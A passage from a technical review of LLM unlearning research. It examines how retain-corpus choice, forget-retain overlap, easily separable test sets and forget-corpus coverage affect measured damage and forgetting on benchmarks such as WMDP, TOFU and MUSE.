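Here n_i is the number of questions in subject i, N is the total, and Δ_i is the change in that subject's accuracy. Virology makes up 1.2% of the test, so a fall of 26.5 points lowers the average by only 0.3 points. Even if Zephyr had answered every virology question incorrectly, the average would have fallen by 0.6 points. If all 57 subjects had equal weight, the 26.5-point fall would lower the average slightly more, but still by less than half a point.

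The four subjects contain under 4% of the questions but account for about half of the correct answers lost. So the one-point drop in MMLU comes mostly from severe damage in two small subjects and slight damage across the rest of the test.

Scores are also noisy in subjects with only 100 to 166 questions, where the standard error is about four or five points. The loss in college biology could therefore be partly due to chance, but the losses in virology and computer security are much too large for chance to explain.

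The measured damage also depends on which near-domain subject an experimenter scores. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) trains with WikiText and uses college biology and computer security as its near-domain questions. For Zephyr under RMU, the score fell less than a fifth as much in college biology as in virology, so the college biology score would have missed most of the damage to biological knowledge.

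### Four combinations of training text and questions

An experimenter can use near-domain or general text for training, and near-domain or general questions for scoring. Each combination affects how entangled the hazardous knowledge appears:

| Retain corpus | Retain questions | Effect on apparent entanglement |
|---|---|---|
| General | General | Hides it, because near-domain damage barely changes the average |
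| General | Near-domain | Inflates it, because nothing in training protected the near-domain knowledge |
| Near-domain | Near-domain | Gives the fairest estimate, but hides entanglement if the corpus blocks forgetting or contains the answers |
| Near-domain | General | Hides near-domain damage, and can make the hazard look entangled with unrelated knowledge that had no protection |

The WMDP run on Zephyr showed that general retain text can lead to either mistake, depending on whether the experimenter scores the model on all of MMLU or only on its virology questions.

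Including neighbouring subjects in both the retain set and the evaluation tests whether a method can preserve knowledge of those subjects when trained to do so. The evaluation questions should come from documents outside the retain set, since the model may otherwise have trained on the answers. The experimenter should also compare runs at the same level of forgetting, because a retain set that prevents the removal of hazardous knowledge will also prevent damage to neighbouring knowledge.

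With those precautions, two runs can separate the effect of the data from the effect of entanglement. Let D(general) be the loss on near-domain questions after training with general retain text, and D(near) the loss on the same questions after training with near-domain text. Then:

$$D(\text{general}) = \underbrace{D(\text{general})-D(\text{near})}_{\text{due to the retain corpus}} + \underbrace{D(\text{near})}_{\text{remaining damage}}$$

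The remaining damage is an upper estimate of the entanglement that would affect any method, because a better method or near-domain corpus might reduce the damage further.

### Lost knowledge or an unreadable question

A model can score low on virology without having lost its knowledge of the subject. Ling and colleagues placed a WMDP question before each MMLU question and scored only the answer to the MMLU question. The original Zephyr got 55.9% right, and Zephyr after RMU got 29.5%. Without the added WMDP questions, the RMU version still scored 56.5% on MMLU. It evidently still had the knowledge it needed, but hazard-related words in the prompt stopped it from using it.

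They asked Zephyr, after RMU, which pigment makes plants green. It answered "chlorophyll", but produced nonsense when they added an introduction that mentioned biosecurity. Virology questions contain similar words, so part of the 26.5-point loss could come from the wording. That part could occur even if virology facts were protected and the two kinds of virology did not really depend on each other.

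Ling and colleagues' method, RA², did better than RMU with the same retain corpus. RMU sends the activations for forget text to an arbitrary point, while RA² sends them towards the most similar of 5,000 reference activations built from WikiText. With RA², Zephyr scored 42.2% on the MMLU questions that followed a WMDP question. Its overall MMLU score was almost the same as under RMU, and it forgot slightly less. Some of the damage near the hazard therefore depends on the forget loss, and changing the retain corpus may not be the only way to reduce it.

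The weight on the retain loss also made a large difference. Raising it from 80 to 260 increased overall MMLU by only 1.3 points, but increased accuracy after a WMDP question from 29.3% to 43.0%. An experimenter who tuned the weight on MMLU alone would have little reason to choose the higher value. Forgetting was slightly weaker at the higher weight, which may explain a little of the gain.

### Similar subjects and similar sentences

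A retain corpus can be close to the forget corpus in several ways. *Opt-Out* (2024), which removes knowledge about people, argues that general text such as WikiText may not separate a person from related knowledge. Its retain set instead covers ten neighbours of each target, meaning people whose Wikipedia pages link to the target's page and are linked from it. Other experiments use people with the same profession as the target. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka et al., 2025) calls the linked people direct neighbours and those with the same profession indirect neighbours.

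Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, added neighbours that resemble the forget questions only in sentence form. If the forget set asks when J. K. Rowling was born, a neighbour of this kind asks when Nelson Mandela was born. To measure the resemblance, they replaced names, dates and similar details with a placeholder and compared the masked questions, s′₁ and s′₂:

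$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{lev}(s'_1,s'_2)}{\max(|s'_1|,|s'_2|)}$$

The Levenshtein distance, lev, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one question into the other. Chang and Lee counted questions as similar in form if they scored 0.75 or above, and made sure the linked and same-profession neighbours scored 0.4 or below.

They then removed knowledge about ten famous people from Llama 3 8B with four methods, tuned to reach similar levels of forgetting. They combined word overlap, meaning, probability and factual agreement into one utility score. The table shows how much of that score the model lost on each kind of neighbour, with no retain corpus:

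| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Same sentence form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| Negative preference optimization | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| Direct preference optimization, which favours refusals over the old answers | 76% | 70% | 82% |

Every method did the most damage to neighbours with the same sentence form, which is surprising if damage spreads mainly by subject. A plausible explanation is that questions with the same form usually ask for the same kind of fact, such as a date of birth, and the model may be losing its ability to recall birth dates in general. When Chang and Lee reworded the questions, the gap remained (56% against 49% under gradient ascent), which suggests that wording alone isn't the cause.

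Chang and Lee report the same pattern on TOFU, but their published scores show a larger loss for same-profession neighbours with three of the four methods. They may have swapped two columns by mistake.

Next, they used each kind of neighbour as the retain corpus and scored all three. They tried two retain losses: ordinary training on the retained answers, and a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. Averaging the four methods' published scores gives these losses, with ordinary training before the slash and the penalty after it:

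| Retain corpus | Loss on linked people | Loss on same profession | Loss on same sentence form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 57% | 66% |
| Linked people | 50% / 60% | 50% / 62% | 61% / 67% |
| Same profession | 57% / 59% | 55% / 62% | 62% / 64% |
| Same sentence form | 54% / 54% | 50% / 54% | 47% / 58% |

Text about people in the same profession was hardly better than no retain corpus, and with the penalty it was slightly worse for two of the three groups. Questions with the same sentence form gave the lowest loss, or came within half a point of it, in five of the six comparisons. The differences are small, each average covers only four methods, and the level of forgetting varied somewhat between runs. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a retain corpus will protect a subject just because it comes from that subject.

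Chang and Lee did not test general text or hazardous knowledge, so their results don't settle the choice that Li and colleagues faced. The results do suggest another option, which is to choose retain text that matches the forget set in style but not in subject. The WMDP biology forget corpus consists of research papers, while WikiText consists of encyclopedia articles, so they differ in both. Geology or astronomy papers would match the style without containing any biology. However, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that later training on text with a similar sentence form tends to bring removed content back more than training on text about a similar topic does, so this option may carry the same risk that made Li and colleagues avoid near-domain text.

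### Protecting near-domain knowledge in a second stage

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses general and near-domain data in different stages of training. It divides the retain set into "remote" examples, which have little to do with the target, and "adjacent" examples, which are closely related to it. The first stage raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on remote examples steady. It leaves out the adjacent examples because their gradients would conflict with the forgetting.

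The second stage repairs the adjacent knowledge. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss on adjacent examples, g_adj, and removes the parts that would change the other two losses:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\big(g_{\text{adj}}-\text{Proj}_V\,g_{\text{adj}}\big),\qquad V=\text{span}\{g_{\text{forget}},\,g_{\text{rem}}\}$$

θ stands for the model's weights and η for the learning rate. Proj_V picks out the part of the gradient that lies along the forget and remote gradients.

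This step alone was not enough, because keeping the average forget loss constant still let the model relearn some forget examples as long as it got worse on others. Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalize changes in the spread of losses across the forget set. They sort the current losses on the forget examples, pair them with the sorted losses from the end of the first stage, and measure the average squared difference between the pairs.

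Their main experiment uses an image classifier that assigns pictures to broad groups. They removed aquarium fish, treated the other four classes in the fish group as adjacent, and treated the remaining 95 classes as remote. The test accuracies show how easily an average could mislead:

| Method | Aquarium fish | Four adjacent classes | 95 remote classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
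| DELETE, an existing method | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

DELETE removed almost all of the classifier's ability to recognise the related classes, but average accuracy over all 99 retained classes would have fallen by only about six points. The entanglement is extreme because the classifier gives aquarium fish and the related classes the same label, so a method that stops using that label will lose the ability to recognise any of them.

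The experiment also directly supports Li and colleagues' worry that near-domain data can restore removed knowledge. Without the penalty on the spread of losses, training on the adjacent classes brought accuracy on aquarium fish back up to 14.3%. The penalty kept it at 2.3%, but the adjacent classes then recovered less, reaching 78.2% accuracy instead of 87.0%.

The advantage was smaller in a test on text. Cheng and colleagues corrected a classifier that had learned to label toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, while trying to preserve its judgements of harmless sentences about the same group. Their method reduced this mislabelling from 78.1% to 14.3% and kept 85.9% accuracy on the harmless sentences. A rival method, GDR, reached 19.8% and 83.9%. Neither test involved a model that generates text, so the two-stage approach still needs a trial on WMDP.

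### Comparisons between near-domain and general text

There still seems to be no published WMDP experiment that changes only the retain corpus, keeps the level of forgetting equal, and scores near-domain subjects separately, so the closest evidence is indirect.

*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) compares the two choices for knowledge about people. It combines gradient ascent with the same two kinds of retain loss that Chang and Lee used, and swaps a retain set about neighbouring people for the Wiki data from a baseline method. Compared with the Wiki data, the neighbour data raised the average score on neighbouring knowledge from 0.564 to 0.584 with ordinary training and from 0.603 to 0.616 with the penalty. The forget scores differed by about half a point or less. Near-domain data therefore helped slightly without noticeably interfering with forgetting, but this test involved people, who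 are easier to tell apart than two uses of the same virus.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses WMDP with the model Gemma 2 2B. The original corpora and WikiText were difficult to use, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU, so the team had Gemini Flash turn passages from both the forget corpora and Li and colleagues' unused retain corpora into questions and answers. After trying several combinations, they settled on a retain set of half near-domain questions and answers and half WikiText.

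A mixture makes sense because the near-domain half can protect related knowledge while WikiText protects general language ability. It also gives the forget and retain sets the same question-and-answer form, which Chang and Lee's results support. But the retain score came from a 40% sample of MMLU, which would contain only about 66 virology questions if it were drawn evenly across subjects. An average over that sample can't show whether the near-domain half protected virology.

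The missing experiment would be fairly quick to run. Ling and colleagues report that RMU takes under two minutes to train on Zephyr and about eight more to evaluate. An experimenter could use WikiText, the unused biology corpus and an equal mixture of the two as retain sets, try several values of α for each, and compare virology scores among the runs that reached the same WMDP score. Adding a fourth retain set of reviewed virology text would show whether the keyword filter had left out the material that matters most.

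### Doing without a retain corpus

A poor retain corpus can distort the result, so one option is to train without a retain corpus. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) argue in *SHRED* that a suitable corpus is often unavailable, and that any corpus will bias the model towards its own subject and style. Their method trains only on the forget set and uses the ordinary words in it to protect the model's benign knowledge.

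SHRED first has the original model estimate the probability of every token in a forget passage, given the text before it. Tokens with low probabilities tend to carry specific information, such as names and dates, while those with high probabilities tend to be common words and grammar. By default, the method treats the less probable half as material to forget. It then trains the model to match a target distribution q_t at each position t:

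$$L=\sum_t \text{KL}\big(q_t\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

KL measures how far the new model's prediction, p_θ′, is from the target. For a common word, the target is the original model's prediction. For a token to be forgotten, SHRED creates the target by removing that token from the original prediction and scaling up the other probabilities. It can also remove the most likely alternatives, which helps when the model could express the same fact in other words.

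This works well on some stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. On the MUSE task with the Harry Potter novels, SHRED scored 0.519 on retained knowledge, compared with 0.372 to 0.512 for three methods that trained on the retain set and forgot a similar amount. On two tasks with Hubble, a set of models built to study memorization, MMLU scores did not fall.

The losses are larger for knowledge close to the target. On TOFU, the probability of correct answers about the retained authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74, but the overall utility score rose from 0.63 to 0.66 because the model improved on questions about real authors and world facts. On MUSE news, the score for retained articles fell from 0.552 to 0.389, while a model retrained without the forget articles scored 0.550. SHRED cannot directly protect a neighbouring fact that never appears in the forget text, and a broad utility score may not show the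 resulting damage, just as MMLU did not show the loss of virology.

SHRED also removes little hazardous knowledge. On WMDP cybersecurity, it lowered Zephyr's accuracy by only about 3 to 5 points, roughly a fifth of the distance to chance, and more aggressive settings made MMLU accuracy collapse. Hu and colleagues consider WMDP outside the method's scope because it tests a whole domain, and much of the material it covers is missing from the forget corpus. Methods that disrupt activations can remove knowledge beyond what the forget text contains, but this makes them more dependent on a retain corpus. When Ling and colleagues turned off the retain loss in their method, WMDP biology accuracy fell to 24.0% and overall MMLU accuracy fell to 26.8%, so the model had lost nearly all its other knowledge too.

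## Checking the two sets for overlap and for being too easy to tell apart

Near-domain retain text can protect benign knowledge closely related to a hazard, but it also makes the forget and retain sets more likely to share material. General text mostly avoids this overlap, but a method can then tell the two sets apart by style without distinguishing hazardous from benign knowledge. Experimenters can check for both problems before training.

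### Three kinds of overlap

| Overlap | Usual check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| The same document is in both sets | Match identifiers or long runs of words | Reformatted, paraphrased or translated copies |
| Different documents state the same fact | Exclude keywords or search for similar passages | Keywords miss other wordings, and similarity search confuses a shared topic with a shared fact |
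| One passage holds a fact to lose and a fact to keep | Read a random sample | Rare cases, and anything the reader lacks the expertise to spot |

When a document appears in both sets, the forget and retain losses work against each other on it, so the hazardous knowledge looks harder to remove than it is. Exact matching finds most shared documents, but Jha and colleagues point out that a difference in whitespace or capitalization can be enough to prevent a match.

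Keyword exclusion, which Li and colleagues used for WMDP's biology retain corpus, can remove harmless text too. Similarity search compares meaning instead. *RapidUn* (2025) scores each retain passage r by its closest match in the forget set, where e is the list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning:

$$s(r)=\max_{f\in D_f}\cos\big(e(r),e(f)\big)$$

The overlap between the sets is the average of s over all retain passages. In one test, raising this average from 0.20 to 0.75 increased a baseline method's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on clean text only from 45.2 to 48.5, so a high average is not a serious fault in itself. The sets can also contain a few near-copies even when the average is low. Reading the highest-scoring pairs is more useful than relying on the average, because two passages about the same virus can score high without sharing any facts.

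A sample has to be fairly large to catch mixed passages. If 1% of the passages are mixed, someone who reads 100 at random has a 37% chance of seeing none of them. Reading 300 reduces that to 5%.

### The same facts in both sets

In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a synthetic dataset whose forget and retain documents deliberately share facts. They had GPT-4 invent 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles, such as an interview and a list. Each document covers the same 60 professors plus 12 who appear nowhere else. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on all five documents and then tried to remove the first from the model.

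A successful removal should cost the model only the 12 professors unique to that document, since the other four documents still contain the 60 shared ones. This table gives the word overlap with the correct answers for each group of professors, and the average score on six general tests:

| Model | Unique to the forget document | Shared | Unique to the retain documents | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
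| Before removal | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained without the forget document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Negative preference optimization | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain documents | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |

Relative to the retrained model, eight of the nine unlearning methods tested removed a clearly larger share of the shared knowledge than of the knowledge unique to the retain documents. The ninth, RMU, removed about a quarter of each. The general tests barely showed these losses.

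The retrained model shows that the shared facts can survive without the unique ones. The methods damaged the shared facts at least partly because the forget document included them. Five-sixths of its profiles were ones the model was supposed to keep. Someone removing a hazard can delete the benign facts from the forget corpus first, whereas someone removing a copyrighted document may have to accept the damage because the exact wording has to go. The WMDP biology corpus is an obvious candidate for this filtering because it consists of whole research papers.

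### Facts that share a passage

Cleaning the forget corpus may not be enough if the model originally learned hazardous and benign facts from the same passages. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned three models on passages that each covered everything about one of 100 invented people. They then tried to remove 100 of the 862 facts, chosen at random, so most passages contained both facts to remove and facts to keep.

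Each removal was scored by plotting the model's remaining knowledge of the retained facts against its remaining knowledge of the target facts as the removal progressed. The area under this curve is 1 if the model loses all the target facts before any retained ones, and 0.5 if it loses both at the same rate. With newly written forget text that stated only the target facts, the area averaged 0.50, so the removal was not selective.

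The average rose to 0.55 when the team chose whole people to forget instead of scattered facts, and to 0.61 when they instead kept the scattered targets but rebuilt the training passages as strings of separate one-fact sentences. The second result suggests that how sentences combine facts matters more than whether the facts appear side by side.

Surprisingly, the new single-fact forget text did slightly worse than the original mixed passages in all 12 comparisons. The original wording may have been better at targeting what the model had memorized. Neither of the two methods tested used a retain corpus, which might have protected the other facts, and all the knowledge came from fine-tuning. But if the result holds for pretraining, some of the damage to knowledge around a hazard comes from how the training text happened to be written. An experimenter can't change that in an existing model,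 so it would count as real entanglement there, though a model trained on differently written text might have less.

Rewriting the forget text can still reduce damage in other settings. In *Designing Controllable Benchmarks for LLM Unlearning*, Xiong, Pepe and Chang converted the MUSE forget texts to triplets, each naming two things and the relation between them. On the news articles, using triplets instead of the raw text for gradient ascent reduced the drop in retain score from 24.9% to 16.5%, while forgetting fell only from 47.9% to 43.6%. On the Harry Potter novels, the drop in retain score shrank from 53.9% to 18.6%, but forgetting also fell from 82.8% to 55.0%, so it is unclear whether triplets would help there at equal forgetting.

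They also used triplets to measure overlap, as the share of names and other entities in the retain text that also appear in the forget text. If shared entities made facts harder to separate, questions with high overlap should have suffered more from unlearning. After unlearning on the news articles, however, performance fell more on questions with low overlap. Shared entities are easy to count, but this result gives little reason to trust the count as a measure of entanglement.

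### Questions that combine forget and retain material

In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% ask the forget questions and retain questions separately. They then altered two popular benchmarks to show what this design can miss.

One test on TOFU put a question about an author to forget and a question about an author to keep in the same prompt. A model trained to refuse the forget questions often refused both parts, although it answered the retain question well when it was asked alone. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget questions and scrambles the model's input when it finds one, usually treated both parts as forgotten but sometimes answered both. Gradient ascent's score was much more stable, though it started lower.

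In a test on WMDP, one wrong choice in each MMLU retain question was replaced with the name of a virus that is common in the forget corpus, while the question and the right answer stayed the same. The original Zephyr-7B's accuracy dropped by 2% on college biology and 12% on all of MMLU, while the RMU version's dropped by 20% and 27%. The original model's drop shows that the altered questions are somewhat harder for any model, so only the RMU version's additional drop is a side effect of unlearning.

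Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) turned these alterations into a larger benchmark, BLUR, which covers TOFU, WMDP, RWKU and the Harry Potter task. They scored how much of the original model's answer to a retain question survived in the unlearned model's answer. Averaged over five methods, joining a forget question to the retain question lowered this score from 0.29 to 0.14 on Harry Potter, from 0.25 to 0.07 on WMDP and from 0.25 to 0.08 on RWKU. The original model may also give shorter answers when asked two questions at once, which could explain some of the drop, but they published no matching score for it on joined questions.

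In BLUR's version of the altered MMLU test, RMU's score fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the scores of four other methods changed by less than two points. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* suggests that RMU is vulnerable because its forget loss treats every token alike, so an ordinary word that is common in the forget text can become a trigger that disrupts the model wherever it appears. Adding small random noise to the model's activations on retain text during training made the model less sensitive to these words.

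Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, added the control that BLUR lacks, by also joining two retain questions. Retain answers were worse beside a forget question than beside another retain question, so the length of the prompt can't be the whole explanation. They summarize the results in a separability score:

$$\text{SEPS}=\max(\text{RIS}-\text{FIS},\,0)$$

RIS is the average quality of the answers to retain questions in mixed prompts. The retain question comes first in half of these prompts and second in the other half. FIS is the same average for the forget questions. A model that answers every retain question and no forget question scores 1.

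When the task was to forget two TOFU authors, the method that did best on separate questions scored 0.97 for forgetting and 0.72 for utility, but only 0.04 for separability, because it treated the whole prompt as something to forget. Methods that teach the model to say "I don't know" did somewhat better, with a top score of 0.28. Models trained this way had learned to give one answer or one refusal per prompt, so they sometimes refused the second of two harmless questions, and sometimes answered the first of two forget questions even though they would have refused it on its own. Training on prompts that mixed harmless and forget questions improved the results, even with up to eight questions in a prompt.

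As in Ling and colleagues' test, a model that fails only on joined questions still has the knowledge. Scores on joined questions therefore measure how usable a model is, and counting them as collateral damage would make hazardous and benign knowledge look more entangled than they are. Joined questions also don't test the hardest kind of overlap, because BLUR's retain questions are deliberately unrelated to its forget questions and a person can easily tell the two parts apart. Hu and colleagues give a better example of overlap, a question about whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The treatment is routine, but the active ingredient is a toxin that could also serve as a weapon, so no simple rule can assign the question to one set.

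### Sets that are too easy to tell apart

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested two guardrails that leave the model's weights unchanged. One is an instruction before every question to answer incorrectly if the query could help create a weapon. The other is a filter. Llama 2 7B judges whether each biology or computing question would suit a general college exam, and if not, the main model gets an instruction to answer wrongly. They compared both with Li and colleagues' results on Zephyr-7B:

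| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Virology | Computer security | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 44.0% | 52.4% | 65.0% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 45.0% | 57.1% |
| Instruction | 48.7% | 39.8% | 41.6% | 66.0% | 46.1% |
| Filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 48.2% | 64.0% | 56.6% |

The filter lowered the WMDP scores much less than RMU did, but it lowered the MMLU scores by only four points in virology and one in computer security. It left all of Zephyr's knowledge in place. The same scores from an unlearning method would suggest that much of the hazardous knowledge is easy to separate from related benign knowledge, but the filter worked because WMDP questions are mostly at expert level and MMLU questions mostly aren't. A small model can detect that difference without any training on hazardous material.

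TOFU's forget and retain sets are even easier to tell apart. Nearly every question or answer contains exactly one author's name, so Thaker, Hu and colleagues could block any exchange that contained a name from the forget list. This text search blocked at least 99.7% of the forget questions and none of the retain questions.

Test software can also accidentally make the two sets easy to tell apart. ECO's classifier separated WMDP questions from MMLU questions perfectly, but it relied on the word "college". The software put a line naming the topic before every question, and "college" appeared in MMLU topic names but not in WMDP ones. Without that line, the classifier did worse than random guessing.

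If a mark distinguishes the forget set from the retain set, testing on them reveals little about entanglement, because a method can succeed by making the model fail whenever the mark is present. On these sets, that rule produces complete forgetting and no damage, however closely the model ties the two bodies of knowledge together. The rule can also make entanglement look greater than it is. If the mark is expert-level wording, the model will also fail on expert questions about vaccines, and an experimenter who scores those questions will see entanglement that may not exist.

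An expert should be able to sort the forget questions from the retain questions, or there is no boundary to test. But the sets are too easy to tell apart if length, difficulty or a single word is enough to sort them. Pairs of forget and retain questions that match in these respects and differ only in the knowledge they need are a much better test. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found that several methods looked good on a coarse set of questions about the Challenger disaster but not on a finer one. Matching matters most in the questions, because RMU may still need training corpora that differ in style.

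### Leakage from the questions into training

The two corpora and two sets of questions can overlap in four ways, and only one of them is desirable:

| | Forget questions | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forget corpus | Shared facts are the point of the experiment, but copied questions may mean that the model loses only those items | Forgetting the answers looks like collateral damage |
| Retain corpus | Training preserves or reteaches the target, so it looks hard to remove | Practice on the answers hides damage |

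The worst case is training on the same questions used for evaluation. Thaker, Hu and colleagues found WMDP studies that did this and reported success, even though the benchmark came with a separate test set.

Reworded questions are harder to find than copied ones. *MiST* (2026), which trains models for cybersecurity work, drops any training sample that shares a run of 13 consecutive words or tokens with a test. This removed about 3.8% of the samples, but many of those were generated texts that only cited the same catalogue numbers for attack techniques and software flaws as the test questions. In a removal experiment, a filter like this could discard passages that the forget corpus needs.

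The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a layered check that looks for exact copies, then shared runs of eight words, and then passages with a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.95 to a test question. The last step is meant to catch paraphrases, but *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) found that similarity search also returns many false matches. That paper instead retrieves the few most similar training passages for each question and has a strong language model decide whether any of them rephrases the question. This was more accurate than word matching or similarity search alone, and it should suit removal experiments because their corpora are small.

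### A short checking procedure

An experimenter could run the first five checks before training and the last one after it. The early checks also produce labels that help explain the final scores.

1. Match the documents in the two corpora by identifier, then by long runs of words, and delete each duplicate from one side. If any remain, the model will forget their contents less than the rest of the forget corpus.
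2. Find the closest forget passage for every retain passage, and read the top few hundred pairs for shared facts. Do the same for the retain questions. If the damage is mostly on questions whose answers are in the forget corpus, the corpus asked for that damage.
3. Read about 300 random forget passages and mark the benign facts. If most of a typical passage is worth keeping, cut the corpus down to single facts or short extracts. Mixed passages show up in the results when benign facts from the forget corpus fall as fast as the hazardous ones.
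4. Try to sort the forget and retain questions by length, by single words and with a simple prompt. If one of these works almost perfectly, the questions are too easy to tell apart, and a low damage score means little.
5. Search both corpora for the scoring questions, including reworded versions. Leakage shows up as a gap between the questions that have a match in training and those that don't.
6. After training, ask a sample of retain questions alone, beside another retain question and beside a forget question. If the score drops only beside the forget question, the model still has the knowledge.

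## Checking that the forget corpus covers what the questions ask

The forget and retain sets can pass every check for overlap even if the forget questions test knowledge that the forget corpus doesn't contain. A drop in score after unlearning shows that the model lost knowledge from the corpus only if the corpus covers the questions. A drop on other questions needs a different explanation.

### A keyword check

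Hu and colleagues, whose SHRED method trains without a retain corpus, checked whether the forget corpus covers the WMDP questions. They took words of at least seven characters from each correct answer, excluded common words, and searched the corpus for the remaining keywords. They found at least one keyword for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

They then read five of the cybersecurity matches, and four were coincidences. In one, "special" in the answer matched "specially" in a document on an unrelated topic. In another, "downloads" matched part of a web address. The fifth match was real but indirect, because the document shows how to use a command with one option and the question is about another. None of the five documents contained the answer itself.

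The difference in coverage between the subjects fits how Li and colleagues collected the corpora. They built the biology corpus from the papers behind the questions, but collected the cybersecurity corpus through a separate search of GitHub. The biology corpus is also much larger, with 24,453 papers against the 1,000 cybersecurity documents that Hu and colleagues list, so it is more likely to match a word by accident. Hu and colleagues report no hand check of the biology matches, so the true coverage there could be well below 92.9%.

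Coverage also depends on the type of question. About 44% of the cybersecurity questions present code or network data and ask what it does or means. Documents can't contain the answers to these questions, though they can explain how to interpret code and data like this. Two of the four coincidences were questions of this type, including one that requires working through a short program.

### How much of the test the corpus covers

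From the five matches, Hu and colleagues estimate that the corpus teaches 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. Their own figures give about 9% (one-fifth of 46.1%). Five cases are also far too few for an estimate. The 95% confidence interval for one success in five is 0.5% to 72%, or 0.2% to 33% of the test. This interval assumes a random sample, but these were the first five matches.

The estimate also leaves out questions without a keyword match. Total coverage is:

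$$c = m\,p_m + (1-m)\,p_u$$

Here m is the share of questions with a match (0.461), p_m is the share of matched questions that the corpus actually covers, and p_u is the same share for questions without a match. p_u can be above zero, because a document can express an answer in other words and the seven-character rule misses acronyms, numbers and short commands. Hu and colleagues treat it as zero and call 46.1% an upper bound. If the corpus covered a tenth of the unmatched questions, c would be more than five percentage points higher.

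The unlearning results can also be used to test the estimate. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity accuracy from 44.0% to 28.2%, a drop of 15.8 points. Suppose accuracy fell only on the questions the corpus covers, and fell to 25% on those. Even if Zephyr had originally answered all of them correctly, the corpus would have to cover at least 21% of the test (15.8 ÷ 75). If Zephyr had originally been no more accurate on them than on the rest, the corpus would have to cover 83% (15.8 ÷ 19).

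Coverage of 9% could therefore explain a drop of at most 7 points, which is enough for SHRED's drop of 3 to 5 points but not for RMU's. Coverage of 33% could explain RMU's drop only if Zephyr had originally answered about 73% of the covered questions correctly. RMU very probably lowered accuracy on many questions the corpus doesn't cover.

### Generalizing or disabling the subject

One explanation is that RMU also removes related hazardous knowledge that is not in the corpus. Li and colleagues wanted removal to generalize from limited samples, so they did not assume that the corpus taught the model what the questions test, although Hu and colleagues describe WMDP as assuming this.

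The other explanation, which Hu and colleagues favour, is that RMU disables the model on anything that resembles the subject. The WMDP score would fall either way, so separating the two takes other measurements:

| Measurement | If the method generalizes | If it disables the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions outside the corpus | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Benign questions with the same vocabulary | Mostly unchanged | Accuracy falls |
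| Unrelated questions with one word from the forget corpus added | Unchanged | Accuracy falls |
| Open-ended answers about the subject | Fluent, but wrong or uncertain | Nonsense |
| Questions from an unrelated subject | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The second row is ambiguous because real entanglement would also lower accuracy on benign questions. The third row is a better test because the added word is unrelated to the knowledge being tested. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* repeats Thaker, Hu and colleagues' version of this test on nine methods, with a virus name among the wrong answers. Compared with the original model, accuracy fell by 19.0% for RMU and by an average of 43.3% for six methods based on preference optimization. The word alone was enough to disrupt these models, which supports the second explanation.

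The last row checks for general damage. Li and colleagues never trained on a chemistry corpus, so WMDP's chemistry questions can serve as this control. The table shows how much of its above-chance accuracy Zephyr lost with RMU and three older methods. LLMU builds on gradient ascent, and SSD weakens the weights that matter more to the forget text than to the retain text:

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
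|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 84% | 83% | 0% |
| SCRUB | 51% | 25% | 26% |
| LLMU | 11% | 24% | 21% |
| SSD | 35% | 47% | 58% |

SSD and LLMU removed a larger share of chemistry knowledge than of biology knowledge, so their biology scores are poor evidence of targeted forgetting. There are only 408 chemistry questions, so the smaller differences could be noise. RMU did not affect chemistry, so its damage is at least limited to the target subjects and closely related topics.

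Scores can also change on questions the forget corpus doesn't cover, because the questions resemble each other. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained a small model on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other authors it had never seen. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess, and unlearning could disrupt the model's use of those patterns without removing any facts.

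Individual facts can affect each other in a similar way. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, estimated that making a model forget the capital of France weakens its knowledge of the capital of Spain 84% as much. A forget corpus could therefore lower scores on questions it doesn't cover if they ask for the same kind of fact.

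### Unlearning with a small part of the corpus

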